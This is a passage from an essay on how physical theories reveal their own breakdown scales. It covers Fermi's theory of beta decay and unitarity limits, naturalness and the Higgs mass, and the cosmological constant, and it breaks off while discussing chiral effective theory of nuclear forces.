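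The mass of an atom, the stiffness of its bond and the temperature could not show where the classical theory of heat breaks down, because they cannot be combined into a dimensionless number without another constant, such as an action. The electric charge of an ion, which George Stoney had already estimated, and the speed of light can be combined into an action. The result is 137 times smaller than ħ with the modern value of the charge, and about 35,000 times smaller with Stoney's. Anyone who had used it as the missing constant would have expected diamond to behave classically at room temperature.

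Weber's measurements showed roughly how hot diamond must be before the classical value for its heat capacity becomes a decent approximation, and a chemist could have made a similar chart for any other solid. But the chart for diamond would not have given the temperature for silicon, and nothing in it pointed to electrons or the structure of atoms.

The size of an anomaly also did not show how large the error would be elsewhere. Hall's exponent and Einstein's theory give the same shift in Mercury's orbit to within the accuracy of nineteenth-century measurements. Suppose a small body orbits a neutron star of 1.4 solar masses on a slightly oval path, about 21 km from the star's centre. With Hall's exponent, the nearest point of its orbit would shift by a tenth of an arcsecond per circuit, exactly as for Mercury, whereas general relativity gives a shift of 209 degrees.

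## Fermi's theory of the weak force: a theory that predicts its own failure

Enrico Fermi developed his theory of radioactive beta decay in 1933 and published it in 1934. Unlike the equations of classical mechanics, the theory contains a constant whose units alone show that it cannot work at every energy. By the early 1960s, physicists had used this constant to calculate an energy by which the theory must fail, about twenty years before anyone found the particle predicted by the theory that replaced it.

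### Four particles at a point

In beta decay, a neutron turns into a proton and emits an electron and an antineutrino, the antiparticle of a neutrino. Wolfgang Pauli had proposed neutrinos, which are neutral and extremely light, to account for energy that seemed to vanish in beta decay. His explanation was still unsettled when Fermi began. *From Many Models to ONE THEORY* (2025) quotes Werner Heisenberg's view in 1932 that the conservation of energy and momentum probably fails when a neutron breaks up. Fermi kept the conservation laws and treated the decay as a single event in which all four particles meet at one point. The same theory covers the decay of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, and the scattering of neutrinos off other particles.

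One number, the Fermi constant G_F, determines how strongly the four particles interact. Particle physicists choose units in which ħ and c equal 1, so masses and energies share a unit and lengths are inverse energies. The usual unit is the GeV, a billion electronvolts, which is slightly more than the rest energy of a proton. In these units

G_F = 1.17 × 10⁻⁵ GeV⁻²

Physicists did not settle the exact form of the interaction until 1958. Hořejší (2022) notes in *Fundamentals of Electroweak Theory* that the finished theory agreed with many measured decays and a few scattering experiments, all at energies below about 1 GeV.

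### Why the expansion parameter is G_F E²

Quantum theory assigns each outcome of a collision an amplitude, a number whose squared size gives the probability. When two particles collide and two come out, the amplitude has no units. In the simplest calculation the four particles meet once, so the amplitude contains one factor of G_F, an inverse energy squared. Far above the particles' own masses, the only other quantity with units is the collision energy E. The amplitude must therefore be a plain number times G_F E². If the particles meet twice, there are two factors of G_F, and the contribution is proportional to G_F² E⁴. The result is a series:

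amplitude = b₁ G_F E² + b₂ (G_F E²)² + …

Willenbrock gives this argument in *Higgs Physics* and adds a complication. Calculating the second term requires a sum over every energy the intermediate particles could have, and the sum is infinite. Physicists stop the sum at a chosen energy and add a constant, which they have to measure, to account for everything above it. The result is still an expansion in G_F E², but the higher terms keep introducing new constants. At low energies only the first few terms matter, but once G_F E² is near one, they all do, and a prediction would require infinitely many measurements.

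For muon decay, G_F E² is about 10⁻⁷. At 1 GeV it is about 10⁻⁵, and it reaches one at 293 GeV.

### Probabilities above one

The probabilities of all possible outcomes of a collision must add up to one, a requirement physicists call unitarity. An amplitude that grows as E² violates unitarity at high enough energy.

To find the energy at which this happens, physicists divide the collision into partial waves, one for each value of the angular momentum. The amplitude for each wave is a = (S − 1)/2i, where S is the ratio of the outgoing wave to the incoming one. The outgoing wave cannot carry more probability than the incoming one, so |S| is at most 1. This means a must lie on or inside a circle of radius ½ centred on i/2 in the complex plane, so |a| is at most 1 and |Re a| is at most ½.

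For a neutrino and an electron that interact at a single point, only the wave with zero angular momentum contributes. At lowest order its amplitude is

a₀ = G_F E² / (2√2 π)

Setting this equal to ½ gives E² = √2 π/G_F, or E = 617 GeV. Willenbrock uses this condition and rounds the result to 600 GeV. Hořejší only requires the size of a₀ to stay below 1, which gives 870 GeV. *Gedanken Worlds without Higgs* (Quigg and Shrock, 2009) also uses the looser condition but gets 620 GeV because its amplitude is twice as large.

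Other estimates of the breakdown energy differ more widely. *The Quantum Gravity Scale and the Swampland* (2024) puts the breakdown at the energy where G_F E² equals one, about 300 GeV. Gaillard (2002), in *Probing New Physics*, reports the same figure from attempts to calculate the higher-order corrections. Wulzer (2019), in *Behind the Standard Model*, gets 3,000 GeV by allowing the whole amplitude to grow to 16π², roughly where successive terms of the series become equal.

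| Criterion | G_F E² | Energy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expansion parameter reaches 1 | 1 | 293 GeV |
| Real part of a₀ reaches ½ | 4.4 | 617 GeV |
| Size of a₀ reaches 1 | 8.9 | 873 GeV |
| Whole amplitude reaches 16π² | 112 | 3,090 GeV |

All four rows use the same measured constant, so the factor of ten between the first and the last comes from the choice of criterion. Quigg and Shrock explain in a footnote why a choice is needed. The lowest-order amplitude is a real number, and the circle touches the real axis only at zero, so strictly speaking the calculation violates unitarity slightly at every energy. Each author has to decide how much violation to tolerate.

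No experiment could directly test the theory at any of these energies. Hořejší calculates that a neutrino would need about 750,000 TeV to produce a collision energy of 870 GeV with an electron at rest. That is roughly 100,000 times the energy of a proton in the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the most powerful accelerator ever built.

### The W boson at 80 GeV

In 1983 two experiments at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, found the W boson, which has a mass of 80.4 GeV. In beta decay, one pair of particles exchanges a W with the other pair over a distance of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres. This distance is too short to notice at low energies, so the four particles appear to meet at a point.

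Hořejší's formulas show what this does to a collision between a neutrino and an electron. In Fermi's theory the cross section, the effective target area that the electron presents, is G_F² E²/π. Exchange of a W multiplies it by

M_W² / (E² + M_W²)

where M_W is the mass of the W. Fermi's result is therefore too large by a fraction E²/M_W². The error is 1% at 8 GeV and 100% at 80 GeV. At 617 GeV, Fermi's cross section is about 60 times too large.

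The 617 GeV figure is an upper limit on the energy at which the approximation fails. Failure begins where the error first exceeds the tolerance, which is at 8 GeV for a tolerance of 1%. In muon decay the error is never more than about two parts in a million, since *Effective Field Theory* gives it as the square of the ratio of the muon's mass to the W's.

The gap between ceiling and onset depends on how strongly the W couples to other particles. This strength is a pure number, g, and it enters through

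G_F/√2 = g²/(8M_W²)

Combining this with the formula for the ceiling gives M_W = g × 617 GeV/√(8π), or about 123 GeV times g. The measured g is 0.65, which gives a W mass of 80 GeV. The W's mass is well below the ceiling because its coupling is weak.

Nobody could have worked out from Fermi's theory the energy at which it fails, because low-energy experiments measure only the ratio g²/M_W², where g is the strength of the W boson's coupling and M_W is its mass. A light W with a weak coupling can give the muon the same lifetime as a heavy W with a strong one. *On the Validity of the Effective Field Theory Approach* (Contino, Falkowski and colleagues, 2016) calculates the possible range. With g near 0.001, Fermi's theory would have failed at about 0.12 GeV, just above the mass of the muon. At the strongest coupling that makes sense, g = 4π, the W would have a mass of 1.5 TeV. The measured value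 of G_F is compatible with any mass between these two, which differ by a factor of more than 10,000.

The error, E²/M_W², is about 13 times the expansion parameter, G_F E². Dimensional analysis gave the correct parameter but not the factor of 13, which equals 4√2/g². *Top quark physics in the Large Hadron Collider era* (2017) shows that naturalness, with g = 1 and all other numerical factors dropped, would have suggested a W mass of 290 GeV, 3.6 times its actual mass.

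Physicists knew roughly where to look for the W before they found it. In the 1960s Sheldon Glashow, Steven Weinberg and Abdus Salam developed the electroweak theory, which unites the weak force with electromagnetism. The theory relates g to the electron's charge through an angle, which experimenters measured in the 1970s by scattering neutrinos. *Analysis of General Power Counting Rules in Effective Field Theory* (2016) describes this way of finding g. With modern values, the simplest version of the calculation gives a W mass of about 78 GeV, and smaller corrections raise it to 80 GeV. Wulzer points out that this estimate, which came from the successor theory, did not depend on the unitarity argument.

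### No-lose theorems

The ceiling was still useful to people planning accelerators. A no-lose theorem, in Wulzer's terms, is a mathematical argument from established laws that guarantees a discovery if experiments can reach a high enough energy. In Fermi's theory, the amplitude grows with E², so below about 3 TeV either something new must slow that growth or the weak force must become too strong for the theory to describe. Experimenters would learn something either way, though they could not predict what from the theorem. According to Gaillard, the 300 and 600 GeV limits motivated the colliders that found the W and its neutral partner, the Z. Wulzer says that if those experiments had found nothing, physicists would certainly have built more powerful machines to continue the search.

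The search for the top quark went much like that. After the discovery of the bottom quark in 1977, physicists expected its partner to have a fairly low mass, but they searched for it at several colliders without finding it. They had good reason to continue, because without a top quark, the amplitude for a bottom quark and its antiparticle to turn into two W bosons also grows as E², with the same 3 TeV limit. They found the top quark in 1995, at 173 GeV.

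The W boson cured the growth in neutrino scattering but introduced a similar problem of its own.

When W bosons that spin at right angles to their direction of motion scatter off one another, the lowest-order amplitude is again proportional to G_F E². Willenbrock puts the energy ceiling at 1.2 TeV. *The No-Higgs Signal* gives 1.2 TeV if the real part of the amplitude must stay below ½, and 1.8 TeV if the amplitude's magnitude must stay below 1.

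One candidate for stopping the growth was the Higgs boson, a particle that the electroweak theory uses to explain why the W and Z have mass. In 1977 Benjamin Lee, Chris Quigg and Harry Thacker showed that a Higgs boson could stop the growth only if its mass was below about 1 TeV. Nobody knew whether it existed. *Strong WW interactions at the LHC*, written in the 1990s, says there is no fundamental reason why it should exist, but still concludes that something new must appear below 1 TeV. *New Physics at the LHC* (2008), written just before the collider started up, says that either the collider would find a Higgs boson or certain other new particles, or quantum field theory itself would stop being a good description of nature at that scale.

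In 2012 the LHC's experiments found a Higgs boson at 125 GeV, about a tenth of the 1.2 TeV ceiling. The gap has the same cause as the W's. The Higgs mass is the ceiling multiplied by √(λ/4π), where λ is the strength with which Higgs bosons interact with one another. λ is about 0.13, but nobody could measure it before the discovery.

Wulzer writes that since the Higgs discovery, experiments have had no theorem of this kind left to exploit. One still exists for gravity, but it only guarantees new physics by around 10¹⁹ GeV, an energy far beyond the reach of experiments. *A new Higgs effective field theory and the new no-lose theorem* (2021) proposes a replacement that would apply if the Higgs boson's couplings differ from their predicted values.

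### Could the theory repair itself?

According to Hořejší, the mathematical form of Fermi's interaction guarantees that an exact solution would keep every probability at or below one. The violation of unitarity could therefore be dismissed as an artefact of stopping at the lowest order, but he calls this objection "rather academic", because nobody can solve the theory exactly and each higher order brings in higher powers of the energy. According to *Physics searches at the LHC* (2009), W bosons without a Higgs would likewise not break quantum mechanics. They would interact strongly above about 1 TeV, in a way that nobody knew how to calculate precisely.

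*Self-healing of unitarity in effective field theories* (Aydemir, Anber and Donoghue, 2012) tests the objection using pions, light particles that feel the strong nuclear force. An effective theory describes pions at low energies. Quantum chromodynamics, the theory that replaces it at higher energies, describes the quarks and gluons inside them. Quarks come in three types, called colours, but a calculation can change that number while holding the energy scale of quantum chromodynamics fixed. Going from two colours to six raises the energy at which unitarity is violated from 354 to 613 MeV (an MeV is a thousandth of a GeV), while the quarks still become visible at 1,500 to 2,000 MeV. The energy of the violation therefore does not track the energy of the new physics, and can lie well below it.

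In between, the pion theory repairs itself. If a₁ is the lowest-order amplitude, adding up repeated scatterings gives

a = a₁ / (1 − i a₁)

which satisfies unitarity at every energy. *Self-healing unitarity is an optical illusion* (2023) replies that such repairs work only under conditions that themselves limit the energy. Aydemir and colleagues, for their part, still expect new physics somewhere in the neighbourhood of the violation, though possibly a factor of ten away.

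Their formula divides the lowest-order scattering rate by 1 + a₁², so the lowest-order rate is 25% too high when a₁ is ½ and twice the correct value when a₁ is 1. By then the lowest-order calculation is inaccurate even if no new particle appears. The objection weakens the guarantee of a new particle, but the ceiling still limits the approximation, because either new particles appear or the method of calculation fails.

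### A ceiling without an onset

Without a successor theory, physicists could use Fermi's theory to set an upper limit on its own domain of validity, but they could not work out where it would begin to fail. At a collision energy of 8 GeV, neutrino scattering falls 1% short of Fermi's prediction. With an experiment precise enough to measure that shortfall, physicists could have inferred the mass of the W without knowing the electroweak theory. This would have required new data, because the shortfall cannot be calculated from the value of G_F.

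Calculating the ceiling requires a quantity that grows in a known way and a maximum that would also apply to any successor theory. In Fermi's theory, the quantity was the scattering amplitude and the maximum was a total probability of one. Some early scaling laws for language models, which relate a model's error to its size and training data, led to a similar contradiction. The feeling that a claim about AI is absurd doesn't obviously involve either such a quantity or such a maximum.

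## The Standard Model: an expected breakdown that has not been observed

The Standard Model describes all known elementary particles and every force except gravity. It replaced Fermi's theory and stays accurate at energies where Fermi's fails. Most physicists regard it as an effective theory too, because it leaves out gravity and contains no particle that could make up dark matter. A successor should therefore take over at some energy, called Λ, whose value is unknown. From about 1980, many physicists expected Λ to be roughly 1 TeV (1,000 GeV), based on an argument that had worked before. The LHC began exploring that range in 2010, but the particles they expected have not turned up.

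### Terms that shrink with Λ and terms that grow

Physicists write a theory as a sum of terms, one for each way in which its fields can behave or interact. In units where ħ and c equal 1, every term must have the units of energy to the fourth power. The Higgs field φ has the units of energy, so each power of φ needs a coefficient that makes up the difference, and in an effective theory the obvious energy to build it from is Λ. Leaving out odd powers, this gives

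c₀Λ⁴ + c₂Λ²φ² + c₄φ⁴ + c₆φ⁶/Λ² + …

where the c's are plain numbers.

The terms from φ⁶ onwards shrink as Λ increases. Terms of order 1/Λ² typically change the outcome of a collision at energy E by a fraction of about c(E/Λ)², which is 0.01% at 100 GeV if Λ is 10 TeV and c is one. Fermi's interaction is a term of this kind, with G_F in place of c/Λ². As with G_F, experiments measure only c/Λ², not c and Λ separately. The *Handbook of LHC Higgs Cross Sections* (2016) therefore warns that nobody can determine the theory's range of validity without broad assumptions about the new physics.

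Neutrinos may already provide an example. The original Standard Model gives them no mass, but they have tiny masses. A term proportional to 1/Λ would produce such masses. If its coefficient is one, a mass of 0.05 electronvolts (eV) implies that Λ is around 10¹⁵ GeV.

The first two terms of the series grow with Λ. The constant c₀Λ⁴ is the energy density of empty space, and c₂Λ² sets the squared mass of the Higgs boson. Both affect physics at low energy, so if c₀ and c₂ are of order one, measuring either quantity gives an estimate of Λ even before any of the small terms are detected.

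### The naturalness argument

In quantum theory, empty space is full of virtual particles, which appear and vanish too quickly for anyone to observe directly. A Higgs boson interacts with them, and this changes its mass. Giudice (2008), in *Naturally Speaking*, compares the effect to dropping a slow particle into a hot gas. Collisions soon give the particle an energy close to the temperature, however little it had at the start. In the vacuum, Λ plays the part of the temperature, because it is the highest energy that virtual particles can have within the theory. The top quark, the heaviest known particle, makes the largest contribution:

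size of the correction to m_H² = (3y²/4π²) Λ² ≈ 0.075 Λ²

where m_H is the Higgs mass and y, the strength with which the top quark interacts with the Higgs field, is about one.

For Λ = 1 TeV, the correction to the squared Higgs mass is (0.27 TeV)², about five times the measured value of (0.125 TeV)². For Λ = 10 TeV, the correction is (2.7 TeV)², about 480 times the measured value.

This does not contradict the measurement, because the correction is only part of the mass. The rest is a starting value that the successor theory would determine, and experiments measure only the sum. If Λ is 10 TeV, the starting value has to cancel the correction to about one part in 480. *Flavor and electroweak symmetry breaking at the TeV scale* gives a less exact cancellation for the same Λ, about one part in 100. If Λ is 10¹⁹ GeV, where quantum effects of gravity become strong, Giudice puts the cancellation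 at one part in 10³². He compares this to balancing a pencil as long as the solar system on a tip one millimetre wide.

Under a criterion that Gerard 't Hooft formulated in 1979, a parameter much smaller than one, in units of Λ, is not suspicious if setting it to zero would make the theory more symmetric. The electron's mass meets this criterion because setting it to zero adds a symmetry, and the corrections to the mass are therefore proportional to the mass itself. The Higgs boson has no spin, and the Standard Model contains no symmetry that would protect its mass in this way.

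The last step assumes that nature contains no unexplained cancellation, so the correction should be no larger than the mass it corrects. Nobody had measured the Higgs mass when Giudice wrote, so he used an upper limit of 182 GeV on it to conclude that Λ is below 1 TeV. Using the measured mass, Craig (2022) gets about 500 GeV in *Naturalness*, but allows that the new particles could be up to ten times heavier.

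Many physicists expected those particles to come from supersymmetry, a proposed symmetry that gives each known particle a partner. The partners' corrections to the Higgs mass cancel those of the known particles, except for a remainder that depends on the mass difference between partner and particle. The partners' masses therefore replace Λ in setting the size of the correction, and they must be near 1 TeV or below to avoid a delicate cancellation.

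Before the LHC started up, Giudice named it as the test and said that the criterion would fail if nothing new appeared near 1 TeV. He also noted that theorists who accepted a cancellation no finer than 10% had wrongly predicted that LEP2, the LHC's predecessor at CERN, would discover supersymmetry. By 2008, the surviving supersymmetric models needed adjustments at the level of a few percent.

The naturalness argument is weaker than a no-lose theorem, because if naturalness fails, the only consequence is a coincidence that many physicists find hard to believe.

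### The charm quark and other successes

The same reasoning had a good record. In the 1960s physicists knew of three quarks: up, down and strange. A neutral kaon, made of a down quark and a strange antiquark, can turn into its own antiparticle. The mixing produces two kinds of neutral kaon whose masses differ by seven parts in 10¹⁵. With only three quarks, the calculated difference grows with Λ:

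ΔM/M = G_F² f² sin²θ Λ² / (6π²)

Here f = 0.114 GeV comes from the kaon decay rate, and sin θ = 0.22 describes how readily the weak force turns strange quarks into up quarks. The calculated difference matches the measured one at Λ = 2.2 GeV. Giudice rounds this to 2 GeV, and Craig gets 3 GeV from a formula with slightly different numerical factors. Fermi's theory violates unitarity only at several hundred GeV, so the kaons pointed to new physics at a much lower energy.

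Boris Ioffe and Evgeny Shabalin had found this low cutoff by the late 1960s. A first-person account in *The Rise of Particle Physics* (2025) describes the discussions at Harvard from November 1969 that led to an explanation. James Bjorken and Sheldon Glashow had already proposed a fourth quark, charm, for unrelated reasons. Glashow, John Iliopoulos and Luciano Maiani showed that charm's contribution to kaon mixing cancels the up quark's, except for a remainder proportional to the difference between the two quarks' squared masses. Since the up quark is very light, the charm quark's mass effectively replaces Λ.

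In 1974 Gaillard and Benjamin Lee used that remainder to estimate the charm quark's mass at about 1.5 GeV. Experimenters at Stanford and Brookhaven discovered the quark later that year, and its mass is about 1.2 GeV. By Gaillard's account, she and Lee learned from Bjorken that the Soviet physicists Arkady Vainshtein and Iosif Khriplovich had reached similar conclusions before them.

*Naturalness as a reasonable scientific principle in fundamental physics* (2019) calls this the biggest achievement of naturalness. Some of the accuracy was luck. *Just a Taste* (2017) says that a more careful calculation gives anything from 0.5 to 10 GeV, and *Kaon and Charm Physics* also warns against taking the accuracy too seriously. The estimate had another advantage over the Higgs argument. Gaillard and Lee knew which particle they were looking for and had a theory of how it interacts, so they could solve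 for its mass. From naturalness alone, they could have concluded only that something should appear below 2 or 3 GeV.

Two other cases are explanations after the fact. If the electron is a small charged sphere, the energy of its electric field exceeds the energy equivalent of its mass once the radius falls below 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres, which corresponds to an energy of 70 MeV. In the 1930s Victor Weisskopf showed that the positron, the electron's antiparticle, removes most of this energy. In the second case, charged pions are slightly heavier than the neutral pion because of their electric charge. The calculated difference is too large unless something new appears by 850 MeV, and the rho meson appears at 775 MeV.

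| Measured quantity | Energy by which naturalness requires something new | What physicists found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electron mass | 70 MeV | Positron, 0.5 MeV |
| Pion mass difference | 850 MeV | Rho meson, 775 MeV |
| Kaon mass difference | 2 to 3 GeV | Charm quark, 1.2 GeV |
| Higgs mass | 0.5 to 1 TeV | Nothing so far |
| Vacuum energy | 0.003 eV | Nothing |

### The search at the LHC

A decade after the LHC's experiments found the Higgs boson, Craig wrote that they had found no evidence for superpartners, and that supersymmetry had not appeared where naturalness arguments led physicists to expect it. The experiments had also found no signs that the Higgs boson is made of smaller parts, the other leading explanation for its low mass. Koberinski (2024) argues in *The breakdown of effective field theory in particle physics* that the Standard Model is more successful than our theoretical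 understanding leads us to expect.

Even before the LHC started, precise measurements at lower energies had shown no sign of the terms proportional to 1/Λ². According to *Natural Little Hierarchy from a Partially Goldstone Twin Higgs*, some of those terms require Λ to be about 10 TeV if their coefficients are one. Koberinski puts the scale implied by all the precision tests together far above 1,000 TeV. So physicists who assumed coefficients of order one got an upper limit on Λ of about 1 TeV from the Higgs mass and a lower limit at least ten times higher from the precision tests. These limits are incompatible, so at least one of the coefficients had to be unusually small.

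Defenders of naturalness can still explain the missing particles. In "twin Higgs" models, the particles that keep the Higgs mass small do not interact through the strong force, so the LHC would produce far fewer of them. Craig also points out that physicists can propose a bad answer to a good question. In the 1930s Paul Dirac asked why the proton is so much lighter than the mass scale associated with gravity, and proposed that gravity weakens as the universe ages. Observations ruled that out, but physicists later found a natural explanation based on how the strength of the strong force changes with energy.

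It's hard to say what result would end the search, because nobody has derived a limit on how fine a cancellation may be. The required cancellation becomes 100 times finer whenever Λ rises by a factor of ten, but this never conflicts with a measurement. Koberinski notes that a strict version of naturalness puts Λ below 1 TeV, while a more relaxed one allows 1,000 TeV. Unlike the pendulum's tolerance, which referred to an error that someone could measure with a clock, the tolerance here refers to how large a coincidence a physicist is willing to accept.

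### The energy of empty space

The other growing term produces a much larger mismatch. In 1998 astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. The simplest explanation is that empty space has an energy density, also described as a cosmological constant. Its measured value is about (0.002 eV)⁴. If Λ is the energy at which quantum gravity becomes strong, the naturalness estimate is too large by a factor of about 10¹²⁰.

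The estimate is badly wrong even without Λ. Craig calculates that the top quark's finite contribution is 10⁵³ times the observed value. We know the top quark exists, so this part of the problem does not depend on guesses about a successor theory.

Giudice works backwards from the small vacuum energy that astronomers observe. To keep it that small, the theory would have to start failing at 0.003 eV, which corresponds to a distance of about 0.07 millimetres. A photon of visible light has around 700 times that energy, and existing theory describes light extremely well. Supersymmetry could have made the vacuum energy vanish, but only if the partner particles had the same masses as the known ones, and experimenters would have found such partners long ago.

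One response is to doubt that vacuum energy produces gravity as other energy does. Particle physicists measure only differences in energy, so adding the same constant everywhere doesn't affect their experiments. The constant matters only when gravity is included. Craig replies that virtual electrons measurably shift atomic energy levels, and that gravity should act on this energy as on any other.

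In the 1980s, Steven Weinberg argued that if the vacuum energy were more than roughly 400 times the present density of matter, matter would have spread out before it could form galaxies, and no observers would exist. The measured value is about three times the density of matter. If there are many universes with different vacuum energies, observers can live only in those where it is small. Weinberg's limit came before the 1998 discovery and was much closer to the measured value than any naturalness estimate, although the explanation depends on other universes that nobody has observed. On this account, a small vacuum energy would not indicate that any theory is about to fail.

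### Was naturalness ever a sound assumption?

Kenneth Wilson, who did much to create the modern understanding of effective theories, argued in 1970 that particles like the Higgs boson should not exist at accessible energies. In 2004 he called the argument a blunder and said it made no sense. Physicists discovered the Higgs boson eight years later, so the discovery did not prompt his change of mind.

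Critics have a technical reason for the same view. Within the Standard Model alone, the Higgs mass is a number that experimenters measure and theorists insert, as Craig accepts. One common method of calculation never produces a correction proportional to Λ². *QFT without infinities and hierarchy problem* (2021) objects that the estimates for the rho meson, the charm quark and the Higgs boson all compare a measurement with such a correction, which depends on the method of calculation. It also argues that the requirement that a theory be natural is too vague to support figures as precise as 850 MeV.

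Defenders reply that Λ stands in for particles that may really exist. A heavy particle that interacts with the Higgs boson changes the Higgs's squared mass by an amount proportional to its own squared mass, whatever method is used to calculate the change. In 1976 Eldad Gildener and Weinberg found the problem in this form in grand unified theories, which contain particles of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ GeV. Against the objection that no such particles exist, Craig argues that some new scale must appear because the Standard Model cannot remain valid at every energy. Even without gravity, one of its couplings becomes infinite at around 10⁴¹ GeV.

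This reply is fair, but it implies that the estimate depended on assumptions beyond the Standard Model. The successor theory had to contain heavy particles that interact with the Higgs boson, and the starting value had to be one that doesn't happen to cancel their effects. Giudice admits that the cancellation is logically possible, but rejects it because it seems "disturbingly contrived".

Part of the argument was an intuitive judgment, although physicists had a formula for it and could check how well it had worked before. As in a Moorean argument, they rejected a high value of Λ because they could not believe what it implied. Giudice gives a much older example of the risk of relying on such judgments. If the Earth moves and the stars lie not far beyond Saturn, the positions of the stars should shift during the year. Greek astronomers saw no shift. Because they found it natural to assume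 that the stars were that close, they concluded that the Earth stands still.

### Carroll on everyday physics

The physicist Sean Carroll argues from the same framework that we already know the laws of physics underlying everyday life, at the level of particles and forces. He also argues that we can tell from an effective field theory where it applies. Such a theory fails when the energy per particle gets too high, provided that quantum mechanics, relativity and locality (the principle that distant events do not influence each other directly) all hold. By contrast, nobody could have known in advance whether Newton's law of gravity would fail for strong gravity, for very weak gravity, at high speeds or for some special kind of matter.

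Carroll considers the Standard Model, combined with weak gravity, reliable up to at least 100 GeV per particle. Chemical reactions involve a few electronvolts, and nuclear reactions in the Sun stay below 0.1 GeV. He sets a generous upper limit of 1 GeV for everyday processes. Even if new physics began at an energy Λ of 100 GeV, terms of order 1/Λ² with coefficients of one would alter these processes by only about one part in 10,000.

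An unknown light particle could still undermine the conclusion. But if it affects electrons, collisions between electrons and positrons should be able to produce it. Experimenters at LEP, the earlier stage of LEP2, measured how quickly the Z boson decays and inferred 2.984 ± 0.008 kinds of neutrino, close to the three known kinds. This rules out another particle lighter than about 40 GeV that interacts with ordinary matter as strongly as neutrinos do. Even neutrinos hardly matter in daily life, since about 10²¹ of them pass through a person in a lifetime and roughly one interacts. Carroll rules out new long-range forces by a similar comparison with gravity, and says that these arguments give good reasons to accept the conclusion but don't prove it.

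The failed estimates barely weaken this argument. Carroll chose 100 GeV because accelerators have tested the theory up to that energy; he did not derive it from the Higgs mass. He assumes that the coefficients of the small terms are not enormous, but experiments limit those too. The Higgs mass and the vacuum energy were surprising because they were smaller than estimated, and an unexpectedly small coefficient of a 1/Λ² term would make the Standard Model more accurate.

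### What kind of theory comes next?

Koberinski thinks the two failures show that something is wrong with the framework, at least as a guide to the next theory. Such estimates work well in the physics of solids, where they correctly indicate that a continuous description fails near the spacing between atoms. They also worked for pions and kaons. The Standard Model seems to be the exception, and decades of attempts to repair it with new particles have not succeeded. He concludes that the Standard Model's successor probably isn't an effective field theory.

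This goes further than the evidence requires. The estimates assumed that the successor is an effective field theory and that its coefficients are natural, and they could have failed because of the second assumption alone. Koberinski replies that giving up naturalness leaves its earlier successes unexplained and lets theorists adjust any new model until it escapes refutation. Those are real drawbacks, but they don't show which assumption is false, a difficulty Le Verrier also faced with Mercury. Koberinski would still use the framework for experiments. It sorts possible deviations from the Standard Model by size, with 2,499 terms of order 1/Λ², which helps experimenters decide where to look.

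The philosopher Laura Ruetsche had already raised a more general doubt about effective realism, the view that we should believe the parts of a theory that don't depend on unknown details at shorter distances. James Fraser and Porter Williams defend versions of this view using the renormalization group, a method for calculating how a theory's coefficients change as one describes the same system at lower and lower energies. Very different theories at high energy lead to nearly the same description at low energy, which suggests that the low-energy description will survive whatever physicists discover next. Ruetsche objects that the method compares field theories only with other field theories, so it cannot show that a result would survive a successor that isn't a field theory.

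Part of the answer is an argument by Weinberg that Carroll uses. Any theory that obeys quantum mechanics and relativity, produces particles at low energies and keeps distant experiments independent should look like a quantum field theory at low energies, even if it consists of strings or something stranger. This argument considerably widens the range of successors covered, but Weinberg called it a folk theorem, not a rigorous one, and it does not apply to a successor that breaks one of those conditions.

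Rivat (2020), in *Representation and Realism in the Age of Effective Theories*, makes a more limited claim. He agrees with Carroll that the mathematics of an effective theory specifies the limits of its domain, and proposes calling the theory's descriptions approximately true only relative to a range of scales. Someone who accepts this can say that the Standard Model is right about electrons at 1 GeV without claiming to know what an electron is like at 10¹⁵ GeV. Ruetsche's objection is much weaker against this claim, because any acceptable successor, of whatever kind, has to reproduce existing measurements.

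Williams would find it harder to treat naturalness as optional, because he connects it with scale separation. If the Higgs mass depends on a cancellation to 32 decimal places, a tiny change at very short distances would alter physics at ordinary distances, and effective theories work because such changes usually don't matter. However, once physicists have measured the Higgs mass, they can calculate the particle's decays and collisions without knowing what happens at very short distances, even if the mass depends on a delicate cancellation.

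### Reliable so far, and reliable up to where?

Carroll and Koberinski disagree less than they seem to, because they are answering different questions. Carroll asks whether the Standard Model can be trusted at energies that accelerators have already reached, including in situations nobody has examined individually, such as the chemistry of a brain. Experiments directly support trusting it for the processes they tested, and the framework extends that support to other processes at the same energies. Koberinski asks where the theory will begin to fail at higher energies. The framework provides the right variable for that question, energy per particle, but the value of Λ depends on what one assumes about the successor theory.

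A successful test therefore sets a minimum for the domain of validity but doesn't show how much further the domain extends. Carroll's figure of 100 GeV is such a minimum. The firmest upper limit still comes from gravity, at about 10¹⁹ GeV. Naturalness was supposed to narrow the gap of seventeen powers of ten between them.

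## Nuclear forces: estimating the breakdown scale from the approximation itself

Naturalness gave physicists a poor estimate of where the Standard Model fails, and each version of the estimate rested on a single measured number. Nuclear physicists also assume naturalness, but they have more evidence to work with. They can calculate a quantity such as the mass of the proton to several orders and see how fast the corrections shrink. If the corrections shrink slowly, the limit of the theory is probably close. In *Inferring the breakdown scales of the chiral expansions for g_A and m_N*, Ekström, Phillips and colleagues (2025) used this idea to estimate the limit for two properties of the proton and neutron, and the two estimates differ by about a factor of two.

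### Protons, neutrons and pions instead of quarks

In quantum chromodynamics (QCD), the force between the quarks inside nucleons (protons and neutrons) is so strong at low energies that an expansion in powers of its strength is useless. Chiral effective theory instead describes nucleons and pions directly. Pions have a low mass because of chiral symmetry, an approximate symmetry of QCD. If the up and down quarks had no mass, the symmetry would be exact and pions would have no mass either. The symmetry also restricts how pions interact, so each order of the theory contains a limited number of constants to measure.

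The theory's results are series in powers of

Q = (pion mass or momentum) / Λ_B

where Λ_B is the breakdown scale. For a property of a nucleon at rest, Q is M/Λ_B, with M the pion mass. Before anyone applied statistics to the question, the usual guesses for Λ_B in the theory of pions alone were the mass of the rho meson, 770 MeV, and an energy of about 1,160 MeV that comes from the rate at which pions decay.

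Real charged pions have a mass of about 139 MeV, but physicists can vary the pion mass in lattice QCD, a method of solving QCD numerically on a grid of points in space and time. They choose the quark masses, and heavier quarks make the pion heavier and reduce the computing time needed. Many groups therefore calculate with heavy pions and use the chiral series to extrapolate down to 139 MeV. This works only if their pions are light enough for the series to converge, so they need to know the pion mass at which the theory breaks down.

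### From corrections to a breakdown scale

*Quantifying truncation errors in effective field theory* (Furnstahl, Klco and colleagues, 2015) adapted a method that Matteo Cacciari and Nicolas Houdeau devised for QCD at high energies. There, the expansion parameter is the strength of the strong force, which physicists can look up. In an effective theory, the parameter depends on the breakdown scale Λ_B, which they may have to infer from the series itself.

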